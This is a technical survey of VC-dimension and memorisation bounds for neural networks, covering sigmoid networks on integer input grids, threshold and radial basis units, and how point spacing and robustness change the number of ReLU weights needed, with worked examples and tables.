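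The exact maximum number of solutions is hard to determine even for small polynomial systems. A system of two equations in two variables with five different monomials in total can be rewritten with four exponentials, and Khovanskii's formula then gives an upper bound of 5,184 positive solutions. Sharper bounds exist for this special case, but *Descartes' rule of signs for the topological degree* (2026) reports that the true maximum is unknown and that the most positive solutions found in any example is seven.

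In *Tubular Neighbourhoods of Pfaffian Sets and Applications to Neural Networks*, Lezeau and Lotz (2026) study how close inputs lie to a classifier's decision boundary. Their bound for general sigmoid networks contains the factor 2^(h(h−1)/2) for h hidden units. As a possible way forward, they suggest that one might be able to remove a whole layer of functions in one step, because units in the same layer do not depend on one another. Nobody yet knows how to control the growth of the degrees in such a step.

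### What the gap means for circuit size

Before Karpinski and Macintyre's result, no known method could rule out that a single sigmoid network of constant depth and polynomial size could compute every Boolean function of k inputs by changing only its weights. Such a network must shatter the set of all 2^k inputs, so the upper bound of order W⁴ on the VC dimension implies that it needs at least on the order of 2^(k/4) weights. Koiran and Sontag's construction uses on the order of 2^(k/2) weights.

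Pascal Koiran used the VC bound in 1996 to show that a network needs many units to compute the selection function, which takes n data bits and an address of log₂ n bits and returns the data bit at that address. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) explains the argument. Suppose a network with s units computes this function. Fixed data bits add a constant to each unit's total, so they can be absorbed into the s biases. Changing only these biases then produces every possible labelling of the n addresses. The network therefore shatters n points with s adjustable parameters and s units, so n is at most of order (s · s)² = s⁴, and s is at least of order n^(1/4).

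The order n^(1/4) bound remained the best lower bound on the number of units in constant-depth sigmoid networks with unrestricted weights until the November 2026 paper, which improves it only for two layers. Koiran showed that order √n units are enough to compute the selection function if depth is not limited. For a million data bits, n^(1/4) is about 32 and √n is 1,000. If the VC bound were reduced to order WU log(WU), the same argument would raise the lower bound to √n, up to a logarithmic factor.

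## Two-layer sigmoid networks with inputs on an integer grid

Bartlett and Williamson proved in 1996 that if the inputs of a two-layer sigmoid network are integers from −D to D, its VC dimension is at most of order W log(WD). The number of training examples needed for a given accuracy therefore grows no faster than W log(WD). The best earlier bound for these networks was of order W⁴. When inputs are not restricted to integers, Karpinski and Macintyre's (WU)² bound is still the best available.

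The networks have one hidden layer of k sigmoid units and a threshold output unit. The grid's step size does not matter, because rescaling the first-layer weights compensates for it. For example, inputs between −1 and 1 in steps of 0.001 are equivalent to integers from −1,000 to 1,000, so D = 1,000.

### Turning exponentials into polynomials

A hidden unit with weights w₁, …, w_F and bias b outputs

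1/(1 + e^(−b) · e^(−w₁x₁) · … · e^(−w_F·x_F)).

This is not a polynomial in the weights. But if we write s for e^(−b) and uⱼ for e^(−wⱼ), it becomes

1/(1 + s · u₁^x₁ · … · u_F^x_F).

Since the inputs are integers, the new variables appear only with integer exponents. Multiplying the numerator and denominator by the same powers of these variables removes any negative exponents.

The next table shows this for a network with one input x and one hidden unit, where the output unit has weight v and bias c. The output unit's total is c plus v times the hidden output. Multiplying this total by the denominator does not change its sign, because s and u are positive.

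| x | Hidden output | Polynomial with the same sign as the total | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/(1 + su²) | v + c(1 + su²) | 4 |
| 1 | 1/(1 + su) | v + c(1 + su) | 3 |
| 0 | 1/(1 + s) | v + c(1 + s) | 2 |
| −1 | u/(u + s) | vu + c(u + s) | 2 |
| −2 | u²/(u² + s) | vu² + c(u² + s) | 3 |

The general proof follows the same steps.

1. Fix an input. Each hidden unit's output is a fraction whose denominator has degree at most FD + 1 in the new variables.
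2. Multiply the output unit's total by all k denominators. The term of highest degree is c times the product of the denominators, so the result is a polynomial of degree at most k(FD + 1) + 1.
3. Each weight or bias corresponds to one variable, so there are still W variables. The degree is at most D times the number of first-layer connections, plus k + 1. The network has a weight for each of these connections and k + 1 biases, so the degree is at most WD.
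4. The label of every input is now the sign of a polynomial of degree at most WD in W variables. Letting s and u take negative values as well can only add labellings. By the sign-pattern lemma, the VC dimension is therefore at most

   1 + W log₂(4eWD · log₂(2eWD)).

D affects only the degree, which is why it appears inside the logarithm. Doubling D doubles the degree, which multiplies the number of sign patterns in the lemma by 2^W. Each additional shattered point requires twice as many labellings, so the VC dimension bound rises by only slightly more than W.

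The small network with two inputs and three hidden units has 13 weights and biases, and the degree in step 2 is 6D + 4. The table compares the resulting bound with the number of grid points, which is also an upper bound on the VC dimension.

| D | Grid points | Bound from the polynomials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 122 |
| 6 | 169 | 153 |
| 128 | 66,049 | 217 |
| 32,768 | about 4.3 billion | 331 |

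The number of grid points is the smaller limit for D up to 5, and the polynomial bound is smaller from D = 6 on. Even for D = 32,768, the polynomial bound is far below the 9,494 that the general formula gives for real inputs.

The same proof works for the pseudodimension, because comparing the output with a different threshold for each input only changes the constant that goes with c in each polynomial.

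### The number of hidden units in the textbook bound

Anthony and Bartlett give the bound as 2W log₂(60FD), where F is the fan-in; Bartlett and Williamson have W in place of F. In a fully connected network with k hidden units, W is roughly kF, so Bartlett and Williamson's bound has an extra factor of about k inside the logarithm.

The derivation above does not remove k. Anthony and Bartlett use the same substitution but state that the final polynomial has degree at most 3FD + 2, however many hidden units there are. This is too low for three or more units. For example, let three hidden units each receive the single input x = 1, with D = 1. The polynomial then contains the term

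c(1 + s₁u₁)(1 + s₂u₂)(1 + s₃u₃),

which has degree 7, while 3FD + 2 is 5. The book gives no reason for leaving out k. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* uses the same polynomial for Boolean inputs and counts its degree as h(n + 1) + 1, where h is the number of hidden units.

For many networks the textbook figures are still correct, because the constants in the formula are larger than necessary. The leading factor of 2 comes from a simple way of solving the final inequality, and the more careful solution in step 4 replaces it with a factor close to 1. The next table gives bounds per weight for a network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden units and 78,601 weights and biases.

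| Inputs | D | Textbook formula | Degree with k, simple solution | Degree with k, careful solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black and white | 1 | 31 | 40 | 24 |
| 8-bit | 128 | 45 | 54 | 31 |
| 16-bit | 32,768 | 61 | 70 | 40 |

In the textbook formula, each doubling of D adds 2W, so going from 8-bit to 16-bit inputs adds 16W. The careful solution adds about half as much. With 784 inputs and D = 1, its bound is lower than the textbook bound for up to about 10,000 hidden units.

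The missing argument matters sooner when fan-ins are small. If each hidden unit has nine inputs and D = 1, the textbook formula gives 18 points per weight. The careful solution proves this figure only for up to about 200 hidden units. For a million units, it gives 31 points per weight.

Anthony and Bartlett conclude that for fixed F and D the VC dimension grows only linearly with W. A different argument also shows this. A hidden unit with F inputs can receive at most (2D + 1)^F different input vectors, so a table with one entry per vector can list the unit's contributions to the output. The output total is c plus one entry from each of the k tables. A single threshold unit with k(2D + 1)^F inputs, each 0 or 1, can compute the same labels by using the table entries as its weights. The network's VC dimension is therefore at most k(2D + 1)^F + 1, for any activation function. With nine inputs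 per unit and D = 1, this bound is nearly 1,800 points per weight, a large constant that does not grow with k.

### Radial basis units

Bartlett and Williamson prove a bound of the same order for radial basis units, whose output depends on the distance between the input and an adjustable centre. A common choice is the Gaussian e^(−‖x − p‖²), where p is the centre. It splits into three factors:

e^(−‖x‖²) · e^(2p·x) · e^(−‖p‖²).

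The first factor is a known number for each input. The second is a product of powers of the variables e^(2pⱼ), with the integer inputs as exponents. The third does not depend on the input, so the output weight can absorb it. The label is again the sign of a polynomial of degree at most WD. If each unit also has an adjustable width, the degree grows with D² instead of D, which at most doubles the log D term.

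A lower bound comes close to this. Schmitt (2001), in *Radial Basis Function Neural Networks Have Superlinear VC Dimension*, proved that standard networks of this kind with one hidden layer and a reasonable size have a VC dimension of at least order W log k, even if the number of input coordinates is fixed. In that case, a grid with a fixed D has too few points for the VC dimension of large networks to reach this order, so D must grow with the network.

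### Why a second hidden layer breaks the proof

A unit in a second hidden layer receives the outputs of the first layer, which are usually not integers. If t stands for e^(−v), where v is one of its weights, its output contains factors such as

t^(1/(1 + su)).

The exponent depends on the first-layer weights, so multiplication cannot turn this expression into a polynomial. The output unit avoids this problem because only the sign of its total input matters.

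The bound does not hold for deep networks. Koiran and Sontag's construction can compute every Boolean function of 20 inputs, so it shatters all 1,048,576 possible input vectors. With sigmoid units, it needs at most 38,930 weights and biases. By the formula in step 4 with D = 1, a two-layer sigmoid network of the same size can shatter at most about 889,000 points. Depth therefore increases the largest possible VC dimension of sigmoid networks with Boolean inputs. For real inputs, the known bounds are too far apart to show this.

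It is unclear whether the VC dimension is still of order W log(WD) with exactly two hidden layers. Maass's permutation construction reaches W log W on Boolean inputs, which is consistent with that order, but the best known upper bound for sigmoid units is again (WU)².

The proof also relies on the particular form of the sigmoid, as Anthony and Bartlett note, although it works for tanh, which is a rescaled sigmoid. They doubt that it extends to arbitrary finite sets of inputs, because it requires every coordinate to be a small integer multiple of some fixed number. For example, inputs of 1 and √2 produce the powers u and u^√2, and no change of step size makes both exponents integers.

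### Does a finer grid really add capacity?

For any particular network, the VC dimension eventually stops growing with D, although the bound keeps rising. The VC dimension for real inputs is finite, and a fine enough grid reaches it. Take the largest set of real inputs that the network shatters, with one weight setting for each labelling. A small change to the output bias makes every output total nonzero. Since the totals vary continuously with the inputs, each input can then be moved slightly to a point with rational coordinates without changing any label. Multiplying all coordinates by a common denominator puts the points on an integer grid, and dividing the first-layer weights by the same number restores the outputs.

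In some networks the resolution never matters, and the factor log D in the bound is an artifact of the proof. With a single hidden unit, the output total is monotonic in the hidden unit's weighted sum, so the network can only divide the inputs with a hyperplane. Its VC dimension is n + 1 for every D, although the bound grows with D. Radial basis networks with a single input are another example. Schmitt showed in *Descartes' Rule of Signs for Radial Basis Function Neural Networks* that, under certain restrictions on their parameters, their VC dimension is at most linear even for real inputs.

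In other networks, a finer grid raises the VC dimension because it has more points. For example, a network with one input and 100 hidden units has 301 weights and biases. With D = 1 there are only three possible inputs, so its VC dimension is 3. With D = 50 there are 101, and the network can shatter all of them by placing one steep sigmoid between each pair of neighbouring points and choosing the output weights so that the total changes sign wherever the label changes. The VC dimension rises from 3 to 101 while W stays the same. This increase is much faster than logarithmic, but it can't continue indefinitely.

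For image-sized inputs, the number of grid points does not limit the VC dimension, and a network can shatter about one point per weight even on a coarse grid. Anthony and Bartlett show this with threshold units on the corners of the n-dimensional cube, where every coordinate is 0 or 1.

1. Choose k corners such that any two differ in at least three coordinates, and assign a hidden unit to each.
2. The n neighbours of a chosen corner, which differ from it in one coordinate, all lie on one hyperplane. Use this hyperplane as the unit's decision boundary, with output 0 at the chosen corner.
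3. Tilting the hyperplane slightly gives the n neighbours any desired labels. The k hyperplanes do not meet inside the cube, so the tilts do not interfere with one another.
4. The output unit outputs 1 if all hidden units do. The label of each neighbour is then the output of the unit whose hyperplane passes next to it.

This construction shatters nk points, and a variation shatters nk + 1. Steep sigmoids can replace the threshold units, so the network with 784 inputs and 100 hidden units, which has 78,601 weights and biases, can shatter a set of at least 78,401 binary inputs. The upper bound on its VC dimension is about 1.9 million for D = 1 and 3.1 million for D = 32,768. Both are far above 78,401, so the true VC dimension could be the same at both resolutions.

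Sakurai's lower bound for two-layer threshold networks with real inputs is the best sign that a finer input grid might increase the VC dimension in high dimensions. Anthony and Bartlett state the bound as order W log k for fully connected networks with fewer than 2^(n/2 − 2) units. It also holds for sigmoid networks and, by the argument above, for their inputs on a fine enough grid. Maass listed as an open question whether the VC dimension of threshold networks with Boolean inputs can exceed order W.

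If k is close to Sakurai's limit, log k is proportional to n, so the lower bound for real inputs is of order Wn. With k inside the logarithm, the upper bound for Boolean inputs is also of order Wn, so the two bounds don't show that finer inputs increase the VC dimension. They would if the textbook bound, whose proof is missing a step, held for every k, because Boolean inputs would then give at most order W log n.

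### When the real-input bound becomes smaller

The bound for real inputs does not depend on D, so it becomes the smaller of the two when D is large enough. Setting 2W log₂(60FD) equal to (WU)² gives a crossover at roughly D = 2^(WU²/2). For the small network with 13 weights and biases, the full formula gives a crossover at about D = 10^108. For the network with 784 inputs and 100 hidden units, D has about 120 million digits at the crossover. The careful solution moves both crossovers to even larger D.

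Inputs in a computer never get near such a resolution. Every finite 32-bit floating-point number is an integer multiple of 2^(−149) and smaller than 2^128 in absolute value, so these numbers fit into a grid with D = 2^277. On this grid, the bound for the larger network is about 305 points per weight. For 64-bit numbers, D is 2^2098 and the bound is about 2,130 points per weight, whereas the real-input formula gives about 800 million. The grid bound is therefore the one to use for two-layer sigmoid networks with digital inputs, unless the network is tiny.

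### Threshold units with binary inputs

Anthony and Bartlett derive a companion result for two-layer threshold networks with binary inputs. Steep sigmoids can imitate threshold units on any finite set, so the sigmoid bound with D = 1 also applies to these networks. Their VC dimension is at most 2W log₂(60F).

The proof of this bound has the same gap. The bound is smaller than Baum and Haussler's 2W log₂(eU) only if the number of units is more than about 22 times the number of inputs per unit, which for F = 784 means over 17,000 units.

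For small fan-ins, a direct count confirms the result. A threshold unit with F ≥ 2 binary inputs can compute fewer than 2^(F²) functions, so a hidden layer of k units can compute fewer than 2^(kF²) combinations of functions. For each combination, the output unit can label m inputs in at most (em/(k + 1))^(k + 1) ways. With nine inputs per hidden unit, the network can therefore shatter at most about 89k points, or eight per weight, which is less than half the textbook figure. This bound grows linearly with the number of weights, however many hidden units there are.

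The lower bound is linear as well. Suppose each of k hidden units has its own F inputs, for kF inputs in total. The network can then shatter the kF vectors that have a single 1. For each vector, the corresponding weight determines whether its hidden unit turns on, and the output unit outputs 1 if any hidden unit is on. The network has k(F + 2) + 1 weights and biases, so for fixed F the VC dimension is proportional to W.

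### Selecting one of n bits

*New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* uses the substitution to prove that a two-layer sigmoid network needs at least order n/log n units to select one of n data bits by its address. As in Koiran's earlier argument, the biases alone must be enough to shatter the n addresses.

The polynomials are simpler now that all the weights are constants. For a given address x, hidden unit i outputs 1/(1 + cᵢaᵢ), where cᵢ = e^(−wᵢ·x) is fixed and aᵢ = e^(−bᵢ) is the only variable. Clearing the denominators leaves a polynomial of degree at most m in m variables, where m is the number of units. The VC dimension is therefore at most 2m log₂(12m), and it has to be at least n. This upper bound doesn't depend on the grid or its resolution, because the inputs appear only in the constants cᵢ.

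For a million data bits, the formula gives a lower bound of about 27,000 units. Solving the inequality more carefully raises this to about 43,000. The earlier bound, of order n^(1/4), was only about 32, ignoring constants. The new result is close to the best possible, because a two-layer construction by Koiran, cited in the paper, uses a number of units proportional to n. Koiran's deeper networks need only order √n units, so depth substantially reduces the number of sigmoid units needed for this task.

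The same paper also uses the substitution to bound the size of the weights. A two-layer sigmoid network computes a given Boolean function if its new variables satisfy one polynomial inequality for each of the 2^n inputs. By a theorem of Basu, Pollack and Roy, if such a system has a solution, it has one in fractions of bounded length, and the bound does not depend on the number of inequalities. The original first-layer weights are logarithms of these fractions. So if such a network with h hidden units can compute a Boolean function, the same wiring can compute it with weights and biases of at most 2^(O(hn log(hn))) in absolute value.

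## ReLU networks and the spacing of the input points

To have a VC dimension of at least m, a ReLU network needs to shatter only one set of m points. To memorise m points, it must shatter every set of that size, or at least every such set whose points are all δ or more apart. If δ shrinks no faster than a power of 1/m, √m weights are enough for memorisation, up to logarithmic factors. If δ is exponentially small in m, the number of weights has to be proportional to m.

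### One set or every set

Shattering some set of m points can be much easier than shattering every set of m points. A single threshold unit with n inputs has VC dimension n + 1, so it shatters some set of n + 1 points. But it cannot shatter three points on a line, so it shatters every set of m points only when m is at most 2, however large n is.

Sontag proved in 1997 that a ReLU network needs at least (m − 1)/2 weights and biases to shatter every set of m distinct points. A two-layer ReLU network with 2m + n weights and biases is always enough for m points in n dimensions. Its first-layer weights project the points onto a line where no two coincide, and a piecewise linear function with about m pieces then fits the labels. Without a condition on the spacing of the points, depth can therefore reduce the number of weights and biases by at most a factor of about four when m is much larger than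 n.

Sontag's result applies to collections of point sets that come arbitrarily close to every possible arrangement. Sets whose points are all at least δ apart cannot form such a collection, so the result does not show how close together the points have to be.

### Smooth functions force a network to shatter a grid

Regular grids are the easiest case, since only a single shattered set matters, and most lower bounds in approximation theory are based on them. Consider all functions on the n-dimensional unit cube whose values and partial derivatives up to order s lie between −1 and 1. If a network with fixed wiring can approximate each of them to within ε at every point, it must shatter a grid of about ε^(−n/s) points. The argument below goes back to a 2017 paper by Dmitry Yarotsky.

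1. Divide the cube into q^n small cubes with sides of length 1/q. Their centres are the input points.
2. Take a smooth bump that is 1 at the centre of a unit cube and 0 on its boundary, and shrink it to fit into a small cube. This multiplies its derivatives of order s by q^s. The derivatives stay within the limits only if the bump's height is at most c/q^s, for some constant c.
3. Given any labelling of the centres, place a bump of height 3ε at every centre with label 1 and add the bumps up. They do not overlap, so the sum is one of the functions above as long as q is at most (c/3ε)^(1/s).
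4. The network approximates this sum to within ε. Its output is at least 2ε at the centres with label 1 and at most ε at the others, so lowering the output bias by 3ε/2 gives every centre the right sign.

The VC dimension is therefore at least of order ε^(−n/s). Since it is also at most of order W², the network needs at least on the order of ε^(−n/(2s)) weights. If the number of layers is fixed, the VC dimension is at most of order W log W, so the network needs at least on the order of ε^(−n/s)/log(1/ε) weights.

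The constants are easy to work out for functions whose values at any two inputs differ by at most the distance between those inputs, measured by the largest difference in any coordinate. A peak of height 3ε must then be at least 3ε away from the nearest point with label 0. For ε = 0.01, 33 grid points fit along each axis. The third column of the table uses the bound of about 2WU, with at most W/2 units, and the last column uses the layer-by-layer bound.

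| Input coordinates n | Grid points | Weights needed at any depth | Weights needed with four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.19 million | 1,080 | 13,300 |
| 10 | 1.5 × 10^15 | 39 million | 7.3 trillion |

These lower bounds have the right order of growth, up to logarithms. *A general approximation lower bound in L^p norm* (Achour, Foucault and colleagues, 2022) summarises known results showing that the smallest possible error for ReLU networks is of order (LW)^(−s/n), and that networks using bit extraction achieve it. When L is proportional to W, this becomes W^(−2s/n).

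### Two uses of the grid argument in 2026

Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs) have an adjustable function of one variable, usually a spline, on every connection instead of a fixed activation in every unit. Their inventors reported that, for targets with a suitable structure, the rate at which the error falls does not worsen as the number of input coordinates grows. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* shows that this cannot hold for smooth functions in general. Every spline-based KAN with P coefficients is equivalent to an ordinary network with a power of ReLU as its activation and at most order P² weights. Applying the grid argument to that network shows that P must be at least of order ε^(−n/(4s)). For any fixed accuracy ε below a threshold ε₀, which depends on s but not on n, the required number of coefficients grows exponentially with n.

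The exponent in the lower bound may be too small by a factor of two. A construction by Yixuan Wang and colleagues needs about ε^(−n/(2s)) coefficients, and the proof of the lower bound halves the exponent by converting a KAN into an ordinary network with up to P² weights.

*Neural Networks With Dense Computational Graphs Are Not Universal Approximators* combines the grid argument with a result on compression. In the networks it studies, every weight is at most B in absolute value, and every unit divides its weighted sum by a number proportional to the width of the layer below, so no small group of units can dominate the output. For a given accuracy and number of layers, any such network, however wide, can be approximated by one whose width stays below a fixed limit. This limit hardly depends on n, but the number of weights required by the grid argument grows exponentially with n. When n is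 large enough, the smaller network has too few weights, so there are functions that these networks cannot approximate at any width.

However, the theorem applies only when n is very large. In the smallest case it covers, with two layers, one output and B = 4, it requires about 18 billion input coordinates. The theorem therefore shows that such a limit exists, but it has no consequences for networks with inputs of ordinary size.

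### Average error instead of largest error

Step 4 of the grid argument requires the approximation to be good at every point. If only the mean squared error has to be small, a network could miss the tips of the bumps and still meet the requirement. Achour and colleagues settled an open question by proving that the VC dimension can still give lower bounds in this case.

The argument counts functions instead of points. Suppose a class contains many functions, each more than 3ε from the others in average distance. If a network can approximate all of them to within ε, it must produce equally many functions at least ε apart. A theorem by Shahar Mendelson limits how many such functions a class can contain, in terms of a quantity that is never larger than the pseudodimension. For smooth functions, this gives the same (LW)^(−s/n) as before, up to logarithmic factors, so averaging the error does not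 make them easier to approximate.

Measuring the mean error instead of the maximum error does help with functions that only have to be non-decreasing in every coordinate. With two or more coordinates, some of these functions jump along complicated boundaries, and every threshold network differs from at least one of them by at least 1/2 at some point. But the mean absolute error can fall roughly as W^(−1/n), where W is the number of weights and n is the number of coordinates.

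### Storing positions as well as labels

When the input points lie on a grid, their positions are known in advance, so the weights only have to store the labels. For arbitrary points, the weights also have to store the positions, and the separation δ determines how many digits this takes.

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that this costs surprisingly little. Let the m points lie in a ball of radius r ≥ 1, at least δ ≤ 1 apart, with C possible labels. Then a ReLU network with 12 units per layer can memorise them if its number of layers is of order

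√(m log m) + √(m/log m) · max(log R, log C), where R = 10rm²√(πn)/δ.

Since the width is constant, the number of weights is of the same order as the depth, apart from n weights for the input coordinates. If δ is at least some fixed power of 1/m, log R is of order log m and the total is of order √(m log m). The VC dimension of a network with W weights is at most of order W², so shattering even one set of m points takes at least order √m weights. Up to logarithmic factors, shattering all sufficiently separated sets of m points therefore takes no more weights than shattering a single one.

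The network works in three stages.

1. The first stage projects the points onto a line and stretches the line so that they lie between 0 and R and at least 2 apart. The factor m² in R is there because a projection brings some of the roughly m²/2 pairs much closer together. After stretching, all the points have different integer parts.
2. The second stage divides the points, in order along the line, into about √(m log m) groups. For each group, the weights store two long binary numbers. One lists the integer parts of the points in the group, and the other lists their labels. The stage outputs the two numbers for the group that contains the input.
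3. The third stage reads both numbers from left to right by bit extraction. It compares each stored position with the input and outputs the label that belongs to the matching one.

Suppose a group contains points with integer parts 3, 6 and 9 and labels 1, 0 and 1. With four digits per position, the stored numbers are 0011 0110 1001 and 101. For the input 6.4, the third stage extracts 3, which does not match, and then 6, which does, so it outputs the second label, 0.

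In a set of 60,000 images of 28 by 28 pixels with 8-bit grey values, different images are at least 1/3,584 apart when scaled to fit into the unit ball. Each image's position then takes 53 binary digits, about 12 of which are due to the separation. With 16-bit grey values, the minimum separation δ can be 256 times smaller, which adds eight digits per image. Memorising images with higher pixel resolution therefore takes more digits, but the increase depends on the number of bits per pixel rather than the number of grey levels.

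Earlier constructions depended much more strongly on δ. According to Vardi and colleagues, Roman Vershynin's had a term that grew as e^(1/δ²), and Shashank Rajput and colleagues reduced this to 1/δ for threshold networks. Both constructions needed at least order m parameters. Sejun Park and colleagues were the first to use fewer, with order m^(2/3) + log(1/δ).

Vardi and colleagues also give a version for any number of layers L up to √m. It needs m/L weights, up to logarithmic factors, which agrees with the upper bound of order WL log W on the VC dimension.

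### Exponentially close points

Once δ becomes exponentially small, storing the positions takes so many digits that the advantage of depth disappears. Siegel (2024), in *Sharp Lower Bounds on Interpolation by Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that this is unavoidable:

Suppose that a network with a piecewise linear activation shatters every set of m points in the unit ball that are at least δ apart. If δ < e^(−cm), the network has at least m/6 weights and biases. The same lower bound holds for piecewise polynomial activations in general if δ < e^(−cm²).

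The constant c depends only on the activation. Since order m weights are always enough, the number of weights needed for such small δ is of order m.

The proof places all the points on one line, which is allowed because the theorem covers every arrangement.

1. Mark T equally spaced positions between 0 and 1, so that δ = 1/T, and group neighbouring positions into T/2 pairs. Choose any m/2 of the pairs, and ask for label 1 at the first point of each and label 0 at the second. The network can do this for every choice, because it shatters every set of m marked positions.
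2. Along a line, the output of a ReLU network changes sign at most M times, where M = 3 · 2k₁ · 2k₂ · … is a product over the widths kᵢ of the hidden layers. Any one labelling of all T positions can therefore switch from 1 to 0 within at most M of the pairs. It can serve only those choices that take all their m/2 pairs from among these.
3. There are far more choices than one labelling can serve. Dividing the two numbers shows that the network must produce at least (T/4M)^(m/2) different labellings of the T positions.
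4. The sign-pattern lemma, applied to the list of polynomials behind the WU bound, limits the number of labellings to (AT)^W, where A depends on the network but not on T.
5. Comparing the two and taking logarithms gives

   (m/2) · log(T/4M) ≤ W · log(AT).

For ReLU units, log M and log A are at most proportional to W. Suppose that W < m/6. If log T is a large enough multiple of m, it is at least twice as large as both log(4M) and log A. The left side is then at least (m/4) · log T and the right side is at most (3W/2) · log T, so W ≥ m/6, which contradicts the assumption. As T grows further, the inequality approaches m/2 ≤ W, which is nearly Sontag's bound. With curved pieces, the degree of the output can double or more in every layer, so log M can be of order W², which is why the general theorem needs e^(−cm²).

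The inequality also gives concrete limits for small networks. A network with one input and three hidden layers of 10 ReLU units each has 251 weights and biases and, by the layer-by-layer bound, a VC dimension of at most about 8,030. The next table shows the separation at which step 5 rules out shattering every set of m points.

| Points m | The network fails on some set once δ is as small as |
|---|---|
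| 600 | 2^(−268) |
| 1,000 | 2^(−66) |
| 2,000 | 2^(−33) |
| 4,000 | 2^(−24) |

The inequality rules out nothing for 502 points or fewer, because m/2 is then at most W. Finer inputs thus make it harder to shatter every set, even though they can only raise the VC dimension.

In practice, the inputs in a large data set are rarely close enough together for the theorem to apply. Two different 64-bit floating-point numbers differ by at least 2^(−1074), so ln(1/δ) is at most about 745. For a million such points, δ is therefore far larger than e^(−m).

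### Bumps of any width

Siegel uses the theorem to find a class of functions for which very deep ReLU networks lose their usual advantage. In the grid argument, bumps that are closer together also have to be lower, because the derivatives are limited at every point. The limit is weaker if only the integral of the absolute nth-order derivatives has to stay below a constant, where n is again the number of coordinates. Narrowing a bump by a factor of λ multiplies these derivatives by λ^n and divides the volume where they are nonzero by λ^n. The integral stays the same, so a bump can be arbitrarily narrow without becoming lower.

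With one input, this is the class of functions whose total rise and fall is at most 1. Suppose a network has W weights, and let m be slightly larger than 6W. By the theorem, there are m points, possibly extremely close together, and a labelling of them that the network cannot produce. We can place a narrow bump of height 1/(2m) at each point, upwards for label 1 and downwards for label 0. Each bump adds 1/m to the total rise and fall, so the sum of the bumps is in the class. Whatever its weights, the network's output has the wrong sign at one or more of the points, so its error there is at least 1/(2m), or about 1/(12W).

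If the integral of |slope|^p is bounded instead for some p > 1, very deep ReLU networks achieve an error of order W^(−2). When p = 1, the error cannot fall faster than 1/W. Siegel's proof gives the same lower bound for every n. The bound applies to the largest error, and Siegel leaves open whether a similar result holds for average errors.

### Between the two regimes

*Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* (Yang and Yang, 2026) improves the construction for small δ. When log(1/δ) grows faster than log m, the formula by Vardi and colleagues grows in proportion to log(1/δ). Yang and Yang choose the group size according to δ, which reduces the number of weights to order √(m log(1/δ)) for a fixed number of labels and input coordinates. This is of order √(m log m) when δ is a power of 1/m, and of order m when δ is about e^(−m).

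They also extended Siegel's counting argument to larger δ. For two labels, the number of weights must be at least of order

√m + log(1/δ),

up to a maximum of order m. The second term arises because a network with much fewer than m weights needs at least about ½ · log(1/δ) hidden units to separate points that lie so close together. For a million points, ignoring constant factors, the bounds compare as follows.

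| log(1/δ) | Weights needed | Weights that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1,000 | 3,700 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 32,000 |
| 30,000 | 31,000 | 173,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

The two bounds differ most when log(1/δ) is close to √m, by a factor of about m^(1/4). The true order there is still unknown.

Yang and Yang's construction also allows wider and shallower networks, which extract several stored positions at once. If δ is a power of 1/m, width times depth has to be about √m, up to logarithms. A million points would need, for example, width 10 and depth 100, or width 100 and depth 10. The number of weights is roughly the width squared times the depth, so the first network has about 10,000 weights and the second about 100,000.

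The actual constants are much larger. At its narrowest, the construction has 22 units per layer and needs 5,545 hidden layers for the 60,000 images above. Counting all connections between neighbouring layers, it has about 2.8 million weights and biases, compared with about 121,000 for the simple two-layer network. The deep network has fewer parameters only above roughly 43 million images.

All these savings require a finite set of labels. If the labels can be any real numbers in an interval, a network needs at least m weights to fit m inputs, however the inputs are spaced. The network's W weights determine its outputs on m fixed inputs, and for a ReLU network these outputs cannot fill an m-dimensional region unless W is at least m.

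Yang and Yang also leave open whether training could find such weights, and they note that the long stored numbers may be sensitive to rounding errors. In an experiment in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, ReLU networks were trained on random labels for 60,000 images of handwritten digits. With up to 100,000 parameters, they learned 47.6% of the labels, and with up to 500,000 they learned all of them. Both parameter limits are far above √60,000, which is about 245.

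### Labels that hold in a neighbourhood

Robust memorisation requires the label to stay the same throughout a small ball around every point, so that slight changes to an input do not alter the label. In *The Cost of Robustness*, Kim, Moon and Yun (2025) express the radius of the balls as a fraction ρ of the largest possible radius, which is half the smallest distance between two points with different labels. Because only this ratio matters, the scale of the data has no effect.

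About √m weights are still enough for ρ up to 1/(5m√n). The network first projects the points into a space of about log m dimensions and lays a grid over it. The balls are small enough that the grid can be shifted so that each ball lies inside a single cell and no cell contains balls with different labels. The network then numbers the cells and memorises the label of each occupied cell using the method of Vardi and colleagues. For larger ρ, the balls begin to cross cell boundaries, and the known constructions need many more weights.

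The table gives the bounds for 10,000 points with 100 coordinates, without constant and logarithmic factors. In the second row, the construction allows errors on an arbitrarily small fraction of each ball.

| ρ | Weights needed | Weights that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000002 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.02 | 200 | 4,600 |
| 0.5 | 2,700 | 6.3 million |
| 0.9 | 8,400 | 66 million |

One of the lower bounds on the number of weights uses the VC dimension. Let k be slightly less than 1/(1 − ρ²), so that k is 5 for ρ = 0.9. For any labelling of k perpendicular unit vectors, there are two points with opposite labels such that the ball around the first contains all the vectors labelled 1 and the ball around the second contains all those labelled 0. If networks of a given size can robustly memorise every such pair, they therefore shatter the k vectors. With m points there are m/2 pairs, each with its own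 k vectors, so the VC dimension is at least of order m/(1 − ρ²), and the network needs at least on the order of √(m/(1 − ρ²)) weights. This argument works for ρ up to √(1 − 1/n), where the bound reaches √(mn).

The other lower bound is geometric and concerns the first hidden layer. If that layer has too few units, it maps some ball with label 1 and some ball with label 0 onto overlapping regions, and no later layer can separate them. For some data sets, the first layer therefore needs at least ρ² · min(m − 1, n) units. With 784 pixels, ρ = 0.5 and more than 784 images, the first layer alone needs at least 196 units and about 154,000 weights.

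## Networks that reuse weights: more pixels and longer sequences

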